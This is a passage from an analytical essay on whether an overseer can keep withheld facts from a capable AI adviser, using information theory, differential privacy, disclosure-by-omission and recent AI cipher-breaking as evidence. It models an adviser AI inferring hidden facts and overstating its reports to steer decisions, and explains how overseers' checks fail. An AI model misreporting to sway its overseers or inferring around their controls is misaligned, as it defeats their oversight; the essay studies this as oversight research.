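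In an older design, the adviser studies the raw material unencoded, and the overseer hides only which action suits each state. According to Ivanov, Watson showed in 1996 that an overseer can get the truth from a perfectly informed adviser who has almost no idea how the overseer will act on each report. In Watson's model, however, the adviser has to regard nearly every way of matching actions to states as equally likely. The regional manager's beliefs are far from this, because she knows that headquarters builds more capacity where local conditions merit it.

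## The most that any reasoner can infer from its inputs

Even a perfect reasoner can fail to infer the numbers in a secret codebook, because nothing the adviser sees or already knows correlates with them. Supplier accounts and staff memos may correlate with the facts that headquarters wants to withhold, since the people who wrote them often knew those facts or were reacting to them. The second premise, that the inputs and the AI's background knowledge carry information about the withheld fact, is therefore usually true to some degree. Information theory provides a way to measure that degree and an upper limit on what any reasoner can infer.

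### Mutual information and the ceiling

The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If W is the withheld fact and X is what the adviser sees, then

I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X),

where H(W) is the uncertainty about W beforehand and H(W | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the adviser has seen X.

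Suppose headquarters wants to keep its adviser from learning whether a rival is planning a plant in the same region, and the adviser initially considers both answers equally likely. The adviser's uncertainty, H(W), is then 1 bit. A clue that is right 60% of the time leaves −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits of uncertainty, so it provides about 0.03 bits of information.

According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no processing of the inputs and background knowledge can yield more information about a fact than they jointly contain, because anyone who has them could run the same procedure and reach the same conclusion. Longer reasoning, or a thousand copies of the model working together, may bring the adviser closer to this limit but can't raise it. If the only evidence available is a clue that is right 60% of the time, no adviser can guess right more than 60% of the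 time.

The inputs have to be considered jointly. In the design with two opposite codes, neither the signal nor separate knowledge of the state carries any information about the coin toss on its own, but together they usually reveal it.

The limit on what a reasoner can infer applies to a fixed set of inputs. An AI that runs a search, asks a follow-up question or watches how the overseer reacts gets a new input, which may raise the limit.

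To calculate the ceiling exactly, an overseer would need to know how the withheld fact correlates with every file and with everything the AI learned in training. A cruder limit requires only the number of different values an input can take. If that number is n, the input adds at most log₂ n bits to what the adviser already knew about any fact. A message that names one of four quarters adds at most 2 bits, so headquarters can be sure that it doesn't also contain the rival's plans and a list of suppliers. This limit is useless for a folder of memos, because a single page has about 3,000 characters. Even at one bit per character, a rough estimate for English text, a page could hold the answers to up to 3,000 yes-or-no questions.

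Mutual information is also an average, and two clues that carry the same amount can have quite different effects. For example, one clue might indicate which half of an interval contains the state and be right 60% of the time. In the three-interval design, it never moves the adviser's estimate by more than 1/60, well within the margin of 1/24. Another clue might reveal the right half for certain in 3% of cases and be blank in the rest. Both clues carry about 0.03 bits, but when the second isn't blank, it moves the estimate by 1/12, twice the margin. An overseer who knows only the number of bits therefore doesn't know how often the adviser will have reason to lie.

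### How weak clues add up

A single clue that is right 60% of the time is nearly useless, but a folder may contain dozens. If the clues err independently, the majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With 101 clues, the adviser can expect about 61 to be right, give or take 5, so the right ones rarely fall below half. The expected lead of right clues over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of clues, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

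A rule that checks documents one at a time does not limit what they reveal together. If headquarters passes every document that carries less than 0.05 bits about the rival's plans, it will pass all 101. Together, the 25 clues carry about 0.49 bits. That is considerable, though less than the 0.73 bits their individual contributions add up to, because later clues partly repeat earlier ones.

Far fewer than 25 clues can undo information control. In the three-interval design with b = 1/8, the adviser reports honestly if it is at most 75% sure that the state lies in the upper half of its interval. One 60% clue pointing up makes it 60% sure, two make it 69% sure, and three make it 77% sure. With three clues in the folder, all of them point up in 14% of cases, and the adviser then overstates unless it is already in the top interval. If headquarters keeps trusting the reports, its expected loss rises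 from 0.0093 to 0.0168, which is more than the 0.0156 it would lose by letting a fully informed adviser decide.

These figures assume independent errors, but clues in real files are often correlated. If 25 memos all repeat one analyst's forecast, and the forecast is right 60% of the time, the adviser can be right at most 60% of the time, whether it reads one memo or all 25. That limit also holds if the memos are unreliable copies. Suppose each author misreports the forecast 20% of the time, so that a single memo is right only 56% of the time. By comparing many memos, the adviser can work out what the analyst forecast and get back to 60%. It can't do better than that, because the memos carry information about the rival only through the forecast.

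Correlation can also make clues more informative together than apart. Suppose one memo gives the sum of the planned capacity and a random safety allowance, and another gives only the allowance. The second memo carries no information about capacity by itself, and a reviewer would probably pass it as harmless. But anyone with both memos can subtract the allowance and get the exact capacity. To know what a folder reveals, an overseer therefore has to assess it as a whole.

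### Theorems, traces and random choices

How far an overseer can limit what any reasoner could infer depends on where the withheld fact comes from. An AI can deduce some facts from what it already knows. Other facts could have been different but have left traces in the world, while a new random choice may leave no trace.

An overseer can't withhold from a perfect reasoner anything that follows from what it already knows. If a file gives a plant's fixed costs as $600,000, its unit cost as $30 and its price as $50, deleting the line that puts the break-even point at 30,000 units withholds nothing. The same holds in principle for mathematical theorems, however hard they are to prove. The cycle double cover conjecture concerns networks of points and lines in which no single line is the only connection between two parts. It states that every such network has a collection of closed loops that together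 use each line exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for about half a century when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in three pages, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026). The definitions already implied the result, so the model could derive it without being told the answer.

Mutual information cannot limit what an AI infers about theorems, because a perfect reasoner has no uncertainty about them to begin with. The overseer can only make the reasoning harder. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that it did so by combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. Keeping that literature from the model might have delayed the result. The length of the delay would depend on the model's ability and computing power.

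Most facts that a company or government wants to withhold could have been otherwise, so no amount of reasoning would reveal them without evidence. A rival's plan, for example, may leave traces in land purchases, job advertisements and the delivery times that suppliers quote. The overseer can withhold only what remains uncertain given the traces in the AI's inputs and background knowledge.

The data-processing inequality can work in the overseer's favour, because reasoning alone can't restore information that a summary discards. If the overseer gives an AI only the average of 200 employees' survey answers, the AI can't learn more about one employee's answer than the average and its own background knowledge contain, however capable it is. But the summary helps only if the AI doesn't already know enough to fill in what was left out. An AI that knows 199 of the answers can calculate the last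 one from the average.

Fresh random choices are the only facts that an overseer can withhold completely while still giving the AI something that depends on them. Claude Shannon worked out the conditions in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Under perfect secrecy, seeing the encrypted message doesn't change the probability of any possible original message, so the mutual information between the original and encrypted messages is zero. The standard example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that nobody uses again.

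Suppose headquarters wants to encrypt a capacity figure of 40 on a scale from 0 to 99. It draws a random key from the same range, say 23, and adds it to the figure, dropping any hundreds. The adviser sees 63. It would also have seen 63 if the figure had been 41 and the key 22, or if the figure had been 90 and the key 73. For each possible figure, exactly one key gives 63, and all keys are equally likely, so seeing 63 gives the adviser no evidence about the figure. If it already thought 40 was likely, it still thinks so.

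Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Reusing a key breaks that secrecy. If the adviser sees 63 for one plant and 78 for another, and knows that headquarters used the same key, it can tell that the second figure is 15 higher (or 85 lower, if adding the key took only the first figure past 100).

The key must also be truly random. Suppose headquarters uses a simple software generator that starts from the time of day in seconds, which gives only 86,400 possible starting values. An adviser that knows the program and has seen some of its past output can try them all, and then calculate the key from what it knows. An adviser might also infer a random choice from traces in the material that depends on it, such as anomalies in a doctored data set.

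### General relativity from a falling apple

The limit on what a reasoner can infer about contingent facts is disputed, and the best-known claim about it concerns physics. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, imagines a civilisation of unusually bright humans who receive pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars. The pictures contain about four million bits each and arrive ten years apart. After three pictures, the humans have worked out much of the other universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists use their data very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

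Yudkowsky accepts that there is a ceiling on what a reasoner can infer, but argues that it leaves far more room than people assume. He writes that a new bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. Counting bits doesn't refute him. Three uncompressed frames from a 640 × 480 webcam, at 24 bits per pixel, contain 22 million bits, far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity, which fit on one line. Whether a reasoner could infer those equations from the frames depends on how many of the bits are affected by which theory of gravity is true.

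*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 essay by the computational physicist titotal, argues that a video of a falling apple fits too many theories to show why the apple falls. The first two or three frames might show that objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate, but after 20 frames the 21st adds almost nothing. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Two apples in view would even seem to be evidence against Newton, since they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard. Measuring the attraction takes an experiment that excludes the breeze, like the one Henry Cavendish carried out with heavy balls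 and a delicate balance.

titotal's article opens with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites the reader to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to general relativity. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. The two theories' predictions for that fall differ by at most about one part in a billion. That difference is smaller than an atom, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames therefore carry essentially no information about which theory is right, and by the data-processing inequality a superintelligence can't extract any. Its odds on Einstein against Newton should be the same after the third frame as they were before the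 first.

Those odds may still be above zero, and Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, requires little more than that. His model of an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit in a theory's shortest program halves its starting weight, so a theory that needs 20 more bits than Newton's starts out about a million times less likely than Newton's. Such a reasoner would give general relativity some weight before it saw any apple. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would give the theory a decent probability based on the frames, and the objections succeed against that stronger claim. titotal grants that an AI might invent the equations idly, as mathematicians invent geometries, but doesn't count this as deducing them.

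Raising a hypothesis is partly a matter of reasoning, so a capable enough mind can do it with very little data. Confirming it takes an input that would probably have looked different if the hypothesis were false. For example, in 1907, as 爱范儿 recounts, Einstein realised that someone who drops an apple in a windowless lift can't tell whether a planet is pulling it down or the floor is accelerating up to meet it. This ambiguity, which titotal also raises with the spaceship, helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Support for the theory came from other evidence, including measurements of starlight bending as it passed the sun.

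Einstein had much more evidence than three frames. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes in *LLMs can't jump* that physicists already had the laws of electromagnetism, and had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. But they knew of only one anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Zahavy argues that Einstein therefore can't have found general relativity by generalising from data, and that language models can't make the leap he made instead.

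The evidence on how much AI models can infer from their inputs is mixed. When told about an effect of light on metals, a language model trained only on text from before 1900 suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. As 张 observes, this comes close to the idea of light quanta, though the model failed at most such tasks. To test whether a model could find a law that its data did contain, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave it many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It came up with a different wrong law for each. But Mullainathan regards the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as a real conceptual advance, in which the AI introduced some small new abstractions.

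Even if Zahavy's argument is right, it offers an overseer little reassurance. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy distinguishes inventing a new kind of explanation from picking the most plausible of several known ones, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, and accepts that language models can do the latter. Guessing a withheld fact is usually more like diagnosis, since an AI doesn't need a new concept to suspect that a rival is building a plant or that a set of anonymous memos comes from a particular region.

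A suspicion alone often does no harm. Suppose the AI in the three-interval design would normally estimate the midpoint of its interval, but suspects something that, if true, would put the state at the top of the interval, 1/6 higher. Its estimate shifts by more than the margin of 1/24 only if it thinks the suspicion is more than 25% likely to be true. The danger grows if the AI can test what it suspects. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits of information, which ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could supply. An AI that has already listed the candidates can choose those questions, and may be able to get the answers from a search tool or the overseer.

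## Why background knowledge defeats rules about single inputs

An AI that suspects something can use a search tool to look for evidence, but it may not need to, because the information it needs may already be in its training data. Statisticians faced this problem long before AI, when government offices wanted to publish figures about a population without revealing private information about anyone in it. A table that is harmless by itself can reveal such information to a reader who knows one more fact.

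### An aim that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a demanding standard for such releases. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) restates it as the requirement that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dalenius did not expect statisticians to meet this standard in full. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes him as calling the elimination of disclosures "not operationally feasible".

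In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release can meet the standard. In her example, the height of the American radio presenter Terry Gross is secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows only that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows little about her height. If they then learn from the database that the average is, say, 66 inches, they know that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if she isn't in the database.

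The theorem covers nearly every kind of release and every kind of secret. There is always some auxiliary information (knowledge from outside the release) that is useless for finding the secret by itself but almost certainly exposes it when combined with the release. The main condition is that the release is useful, meaning that readers learn something from it they could not have predicted. Without this condition, a blank page or pure noise would easily meet Dalenius's standard. There must also be a secret to find, and the release alone must not already reveal it.

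The proof uses the useful part of the release as the key to a one-time pad. Suppose a file gives the average capacity of plants in a region as 47 on a scale from 0 to 99, and that without the file, every value would be equally likely. A rival plans a plant with a capacity of 40. The auxiliary information is the sum of the two numbers, 87 (dropping any hundreds). Like any message encrypted with a one-time pad, this sum reveals nothing about the plan by itself, but an AI that also reads the file can subtract 47 and get 40.

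Real answers are rarely all equally likely, so Dwork and Naor first extract a shorter, nearly random string from answers that need only be hard to guess. They also show that noise in the release doesn't prevent the attack, because a reader with an approximate version of the answers can still recover the same string. None of this takes much computing power. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) sketches a simpler proof with a reader who already knows every record but one, like the AI that knows 199 of 200 survey answers.

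The theorem doesn't apply to encryption because only the recipient has the key, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the encrypted message. With a database, the same reader is both the person it should inform and the person it should withhold information from. An AI adviser is in the same position as that reader whenever the overseer wants its judgement. The secret codebook avoids the problem only because the adviser there just passes on a number that is of no use to it.

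### Knowledge that the overseer can't list

For an AI adviser, the auxiliary information is its background knowledge. Suppose the head of a rival company once told a trade magazine that the company's next plant would be a fifth smaller than the regional average. Headquarters gives the AI a table of average plant sizes by region, after checking that the table doesn't mention any company. If the AI read the interview in training, it can calculate the size of the rival's plant.

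A rule that checks each document separately would pass both the table and the interview. Assessing the folder as a whole wouldn't help either, because the interview is not in it. Headquarters would have to know about the interview and realise it mattered, and nobody can list everything a language model has read that might matter.

The theorem does not prove that any particular AI has the background knowledge it would need to infer a secret. Dwork and Naor describe the adversary in their proof as "arguably contrived", since its auxiliary information comes from someone who has seen the database and built a clue to match. Nobody wrote an AI's training data to reveal what is in a particular folder. But people often describe one thing by comparing it with another, so clues like the one about Gross's height also arise by accident. A model trained on more text will have encountered more of them.

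The second premise was that the inputs and the AI's background knowledge carry information about the withheld fact. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that an overseer can't refute this premise by inspecting the inputs. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) points out that the impossibility holds even if everyone starts from the same publicly known probabilities. Someone who knows one further fact about the case at hand can still make the inference.

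### What differential privacy limits

Dwork responded to her own theorem by proposing a weaker promise, which limits only what one person's record adds to a release. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output from the first is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from the second is in S].

When ε is small, every output is almost as likely with the record as without it. Procedures usually achieve this by adding a controlled amount of random noise to their results.

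Nissim and Wood (2017), in a primer also called *Differential Privacy*, illustrate the promise with Gertrude, who is 65 and has a $100,000 life insurance policy. Her insurer puts her risk of dying next year at 1% and charges her $1,000. A medical study may find that women her age who drink coffee, as she does, have a 2% risk, which would raise her premium to $2,000 whether or not she took part. She worries that if she takes part, the results might reveal something about her in particular, such as a 50% risk, which would raise the premium to $50,000. If the researchers use differential privacy with ε = 0.01, her participation can raise the insurer's estimate from 2% to at most 2.02%, adding no more than $20 to her premium. Differential privacy does not limit the $1,000 increase that would follow from the study's conclusion.

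Medical researchers want people to conclude that smoking causes cancer. Dwork (2011) notes that this finding raises a smoker's insurance premiums but may also persuade her to quit. An overseer, by contrast, often wants to keep an AI from drawing a conclusion. Differentially private statistics are good at hiding what one supplier charges, but they are designed to reveal conclusions that many records support, such as how much capacity a region merits.

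The protection also weakens as the withheld fact affects more records. For a group of c records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(cε). Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a plant, and the plant would affect the data only by adding orders. With one extra order and ε = 0.01, the release can raise that probability to at most 50.25%. With 300 extra orders, the factor is e³, or about 20, and the probability could rise to 95%. *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) shows that when records are correlated, a differentially private system can leak an arbitrarily large amount of information.

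Unlike checks on single documents, differential privacy limits what a record adds regardless of what the reader already knows, and the limits for separate releases combine predictably. If ten releases each have ε = 0.01, their joint ε is at most 0.1, so an overseer can keep a running total and stop further releases when the total reaches a chosen budget.

### Hiding one attribute completely

An overseer who wants to hide a specific attribute can sometimes do so completely. Strack and Yang (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Signals*, study signals that do not change the probability of a protected attribute. In one of their examples, a bank must judge whether applicants will repay a loan without using information about their race. Deleting the race column isn't enough, because postcodes and other data correlate with race. The bank can instead replace each applicant's predicted risk with its rank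 among applicants of the same race. The ranks are spread evenly within every group, so a rank by itself reveals nothing about an applicant's race.

Headquarters could treat supplier quotes in the same way. Suppose quoted delivery times are evenly spread between 20 and 80 days if no rival is building nearby, and between 40 and 100 days if one is. A quote of 90 days would reveal the rival. Headquarters knows whether there is a rival, so it can convert each quote to a rank within the range that applies and give the AI only the rank. A rank of 0.75 could mean 65 days without a rival or 85 days with one. The AI can use the rank to see that this supplier is slow for the conditions, but not to infer whether a rival is building nearby.

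Strack and Yang prove that every signal that hides the attribute is either a reshuffling of this ranking or a noisier version of such a reshuffling. If only the average estimate of the underlying quantity matters, the unshuffled ranking is the most informative of these signals.

These rankings are fragile because anyone who already knows the attribute can recover the original figure exactly. An AI that knows there is a rival can turn the rank of 0.75 back into 85 days. An AI that knows the original figure can also use the rank to infer the attribute. Suppose it has seen on the supplier's website that the quote was 65 days. A 65-day quote and a rank of 0.75 are each possible with or without a rival, but together they show that there is no rival, because a 65-day quote would rank at about 0.42 if there were one. Strack and Yang can adjust the ranking for information that is already public by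 computing it separately for each value of that information, but headquarters would have to know which information the AI has.

### When the AI knows the statistics better than the designer

The ranking also works only if headquarters has the right ranges. Suppose that without a rival, delivery times run only from 20 to 70 days, but headquarters calculates ranks as if they ran to 80. Ranks above 5/6 then occur only when there is a rival, so the AI can be certain of the rival in the one case out of twelve where it sees such a rank. At any lower rank, the probability that there is no rival is 55%. Overall, the AI can guess right 58% of the time instead of 50%.

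An AI that shared the mistake would learn nothing from the high ranks, since it would expect them in either case. The information leaks only to an AI that knows the true ranges, and a model that has read thousands of supply contracts might know them. Greater background knowledge does harm here even though the AI knows nothing specific about this region or rival.

Diaz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms*, calculate how large such a leak can be. Their designer estimates the statistics from n past cases, while the adversary knows the true ones. Let k be the number of possible combinations of the withheld fact and the input. With probability at least 1 − β, the adversary's chance of guessing the fact differs from the designer's calculation by no more than

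√(2(k − ln β)/n).

For a yes-or-no fact and delivery times sorted into ten bands, k is 20. With β = 0.05 and 10,000 past cases, the adversary gains at most 7 percentage points. With 1,000 cases the limit is 21 points, and with 100 cases it is more than 50, which does not limit a yes-or-no guess. Few companies have built even 100 plants. For a folder of free text, k is twice the number of different folders that might have existed, so no realistic number of past cases would give a useful limit.

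### What a gap in the file reveals

Headquarters can leave out a document it can't safely disguise, but the AI may notice the gap. Economists have studied what people infer from silence since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the argument now called unravelling. In this argument, each seller knows the quality of their product, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and can prove it at no cost. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 0.5, so every seller with a better product would show proof. Buyers would then expect an average of 0.25 from the sellers who stayed silent, so those above 0.25 would show proof too. This continues until buyers take silence to mean the worst possible quality.

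In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the argument weakens if buyers aren't sure the seller has proof. If half of sellers have proof, silence lowers the buyers' estimate of quality only from 0.5 to 0.41, so a seller who could prove a quality of 0.35 does better by keeping quiet. If 90% have proof, silence lowers the estimate to 0.24.

An overseer isn't trying to look as good as possible, so its silence need not reveal everything it withholds. But a gap is informative whenever the decision to withhold depends on what the document says. Suppose headquarters removes the page about competitors from a file whenever that page mentions a rival, and there is a 50% chance that it does. If every file without a rival has the page, a missing page proves that there is a rival. If a tenth of the files without a rival also lack the page, its absence makes a rival 91% likely, and if half of them lack it, 67% likely.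 A well-read AI may be able to estimate this probability better because it may know how often such pages are missing for innocent reasons.

Headquarters can avoid this leak by removing the page from every file, though this also removes it where it would have done no harm. It also has to be consistent when the AI asks questions, because answering everything except a question about competitors creates another gap.

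The physicist Georgy Flyorov drew an inference from a gap of this kind in 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign science journals and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, and the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

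The absence of so many articles revealed that there was something to hide, even though the contents of each withheld article stayed secret. Flyorov noticed the absence because he had helped discover the spontaneous fission of uranium and knew how much his colleagues abroad should have been publishing. A reader without that knowledge would have found nothing odd in the journals. The war might have explained a general decline in publishing, but it didn't explain well why one promising subject had disappeared.

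Flyorov could infer from the silence that a weapons programme probably existed, but not how to build a bomb. His warning also wasn't the first the Soviet government received. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941.

### A guarantee that states its assumptions

Dwork and Naor's theorem rules out any guarantee that holds no matter what the AI already knows. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that the theorem still allows limits for specific kinds of background knowledge. For example, *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) studies adversaries who know how people's records correlate. If the records are independent given everything the adversary knows, differential privacy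 limits what the adversary can infer about a person, not only what that person's record adds. Diaz and colleagues also design procedures that protect the withheld fact whenever the true statistics are within a chosen distance of the designer's estimate.

Their results support a guarantee for the three-interval design with b = 1/8, where the adviser stays honest unless it is more than 75% sure that the state is in the upper half of its interval. Suppose the rest of the folder can reveal nothing about the state except which half it is in, and headquarters has processed the folder so that it wouldn't reveal even that if headquarters' statistics were right. Let r be the total error in those statistics over every combination of half and folder contents. Diaz and colleagues prove that an AI that knows the true statistics can then guess the half with a success rate of at most 50% plus r. Since the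 two halves are equally likely, the AI is more than 75% sure of the upper half in at most a fraction 2r of cases. If r is 0.02, this bound is 4%, just under the 4.5% at which the design stops beating delegation with a ceiling.

This guarantee requires many past cases even for a simple input. If the folder held a single figure sorted into ten bands, headquarters would need about 115,000 of them for the formula above to ensure, with 95% confidence, that r is at most 0.02. It might need fewer if it had other good reasons to trust its statistics.

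The guarantee also assumes that the AI knows nothing about this particular plant beyond the general statistics and what headquarters shows it. Diaz and colleagues make the same assumption about their adversary. One remembered interview could break the guarantee even if r were zero. Headquarters can reduce r by collecting more data on past plants, but to find out what the AI remembers, it has to examine the AI rather than the folder.

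## Whether greater capability extracts more from the same input

What an AI learns from a folder depends on how well it reasons and what it remembers. The third premise of the argument against information control is that a highly capable AI extracts everything its inputs and background knowledge reveal about the withheld fact. The data-processing inequality sets the same upper limit on what every reader can extract, and most readers extract far less.

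### Information that a reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures what a reader with limited computing power can get from an input. Its first example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to almost anyone else.

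The definition replaces the ideal reasoner with a set V of prediction methods that a particular reader can carry out. Each method takes the input X and assigns a probability to every possible value of the withheld fact W. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. On a yes-or-no question, a method that always answers 50% has a penalty of 1 bit, and a method that is always certain and right has a penalty of 0. H_V(W | X) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves, and H_V(W) is the lowest it achieves without the input. The usable information is

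I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X).

If V contains every possible method, this equals the mutual information.

Suppose an encrypted memo reveals whether a rival is building a plant, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A reader who can break the encryption gets 1 usable bit, while one who can guess no better than 50% gets none. A third reader can't decrypt the memo but has noticed that memos about rivals tend to be long. Using length to guess, this reader is right 60% of the time and gets 0.03 bits.

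Xu and colleagues show that enlarging V never increases the uncertainty about W that remains after reading the input X. It can reduce the usable information in X, though, because a better reader may already know more about W before reading X. An overseer should therefore worry about the remaining uncertainty, H_V(W | X), rather than how much the AI learned from X.

Computation can also create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Decrypting the memo lets someone with no knowledge of cryptography read the plan. Similarly, if an overseer's staff translate or tabulate a set of memos, a weak AI may learn a fact that it couldn't have extracted from the originals. An AI that can write and run programs can do this processing itself, so V has to include its tools.

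A design that is safe with one model can therefore fail with the next. The three-interval design with b = 1/8 tolerates a clue about which half of the interval holds the state, as long as the clue is at most 75% reliable. Suppose the folder contains a clue that an ideal reasoner could read with 90% reliability, while the current AI manages only 60%. Headquarters gets honest reports. If it then installs a model that reaches 90% on the same folder, its expected loss rises from 0.009 to about 0.031, twice what it would lose by delegating the decision. If an ideal reasoner could reach only 70%, no upgrade could push the clue's reliability past the 75% limit.

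Usable information is easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, and Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error when V is not too rich. But the estimate covers only the methods in V. Tests on today's model give an upper bound on the uncertainty a stronger model would be left with, but the overseer needs a lower bound.

### Ciphers that went unread for centuries

Old ciphers are a good test of the third premise because their text has stayed the same for centuries and one can often calculate whether it contains enough information to identify the message.

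A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to do this, so identifying the key takes about 88 bits. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but English is so regular that each letter carries only about 1.5. The other 3.2 bits are redundancy, which lets a codebreaker reject wrong keys because they usually produce gibberish. After about 28 letters (88/3.2), only one key is likely to give sensible English.

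This length is called the unicity distance. In general, it equals the size of the key in bits divided by the redundancy per letter. Shannon himself estimated it at about 30 letters in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. With 15 letters there are usually many plausible solutions, and with 50 there is practically only one.

Even a perfect reasoner cannot be sure of a cipher's solution when the ciphertext is shorter than the unicity distance. A longer ciphertext determines the solution, but finding it may take a great deal of work. Shannon noted that two ciphers with keys of the same size can both have a unique solution and still differ greatly in the work needed to reach it.

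AI took over much of that labour in the autumn of 2026. Publicly available, general-purpose models produced dozens of new solutions, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. One of the newly solved texts was an 1809 letter that Napoleon had ordered sent to Marshal Marmont on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the engineer Carter Church gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image, and had the solution six hours later. A Bloomberg employee with no codebreaking experience used the same model to read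 a 1941 Enigma message in ten hours, according to Sciortino's *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* (2026).

The change was fast. In February 2026 Tomokiyo had been surprised to see AI fail at a puzzle from a television series, as he describes on the blog page *An Imperial Diplomat Resists Updating Ciphers (1646)* (2026). The solver has to factorise a 36-digit number into powers of the first six primes and read the exponents 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1 as the letters of ENIGMA.

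It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from deeper reasoning. Deciphering the 1809 letter by hand might have taken weeks, and it had sat in an online archive because historians prioritized other work. Church thinks AI mostly contributes persistence.

Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, draws a similar conclusion from a cipher in a 1653 book by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. The cipher is two lines of 32 numbers. Earlier solvers had studied the numbers alone, assuming that each stood for a letter or a word. The model identified a link to the 32 petitions just before the cipher, since Urquhart draws attention to the number 32. Each number picks out a word in the corresponding petition, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II. The model found this solution in 44 minutes.

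Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, sees the result as typical of the searching and testing that AI does well. Readers of his blog asked whether the cipher appears in the 1653 original, since Jaff cites an 1834 edition. Whoever wrote the cipher, a wrong rule is very unlikely to have produced that prayer. With 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, the chance that 64 random letters make sensible English is about 1 in 2²⁰⁵, so a rule that produced sensible English would be credible even if a model had tried billions of others.

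This is also why ciphers are favourable evidence for the third premise. A correct decoding confirms itself, whereas a theory about a rival's plant, pieced together from a few memos, may remain 60% likely however long the AI thinks about it. Such a theory can be checked more like a decoding when it has to fit many independent records, such as order dates, supplier quotes and job advertisements. The overseer has certainly lost the protection that tedium gave, because an AI may now need only an afternoon to follow up a trace that nobody would have spent three weeks on.

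### Traces that people can't see

Anyone can follow Urquhart's rule once it is pointed out, but people can't see some other traces even when they know something is there. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that they had trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which physicians can't do. They measured how often a network rated a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a random patient from outside it. Guessing would get 0.5, and the networks got 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

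The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases with 0.61. The networks could still predict race even after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

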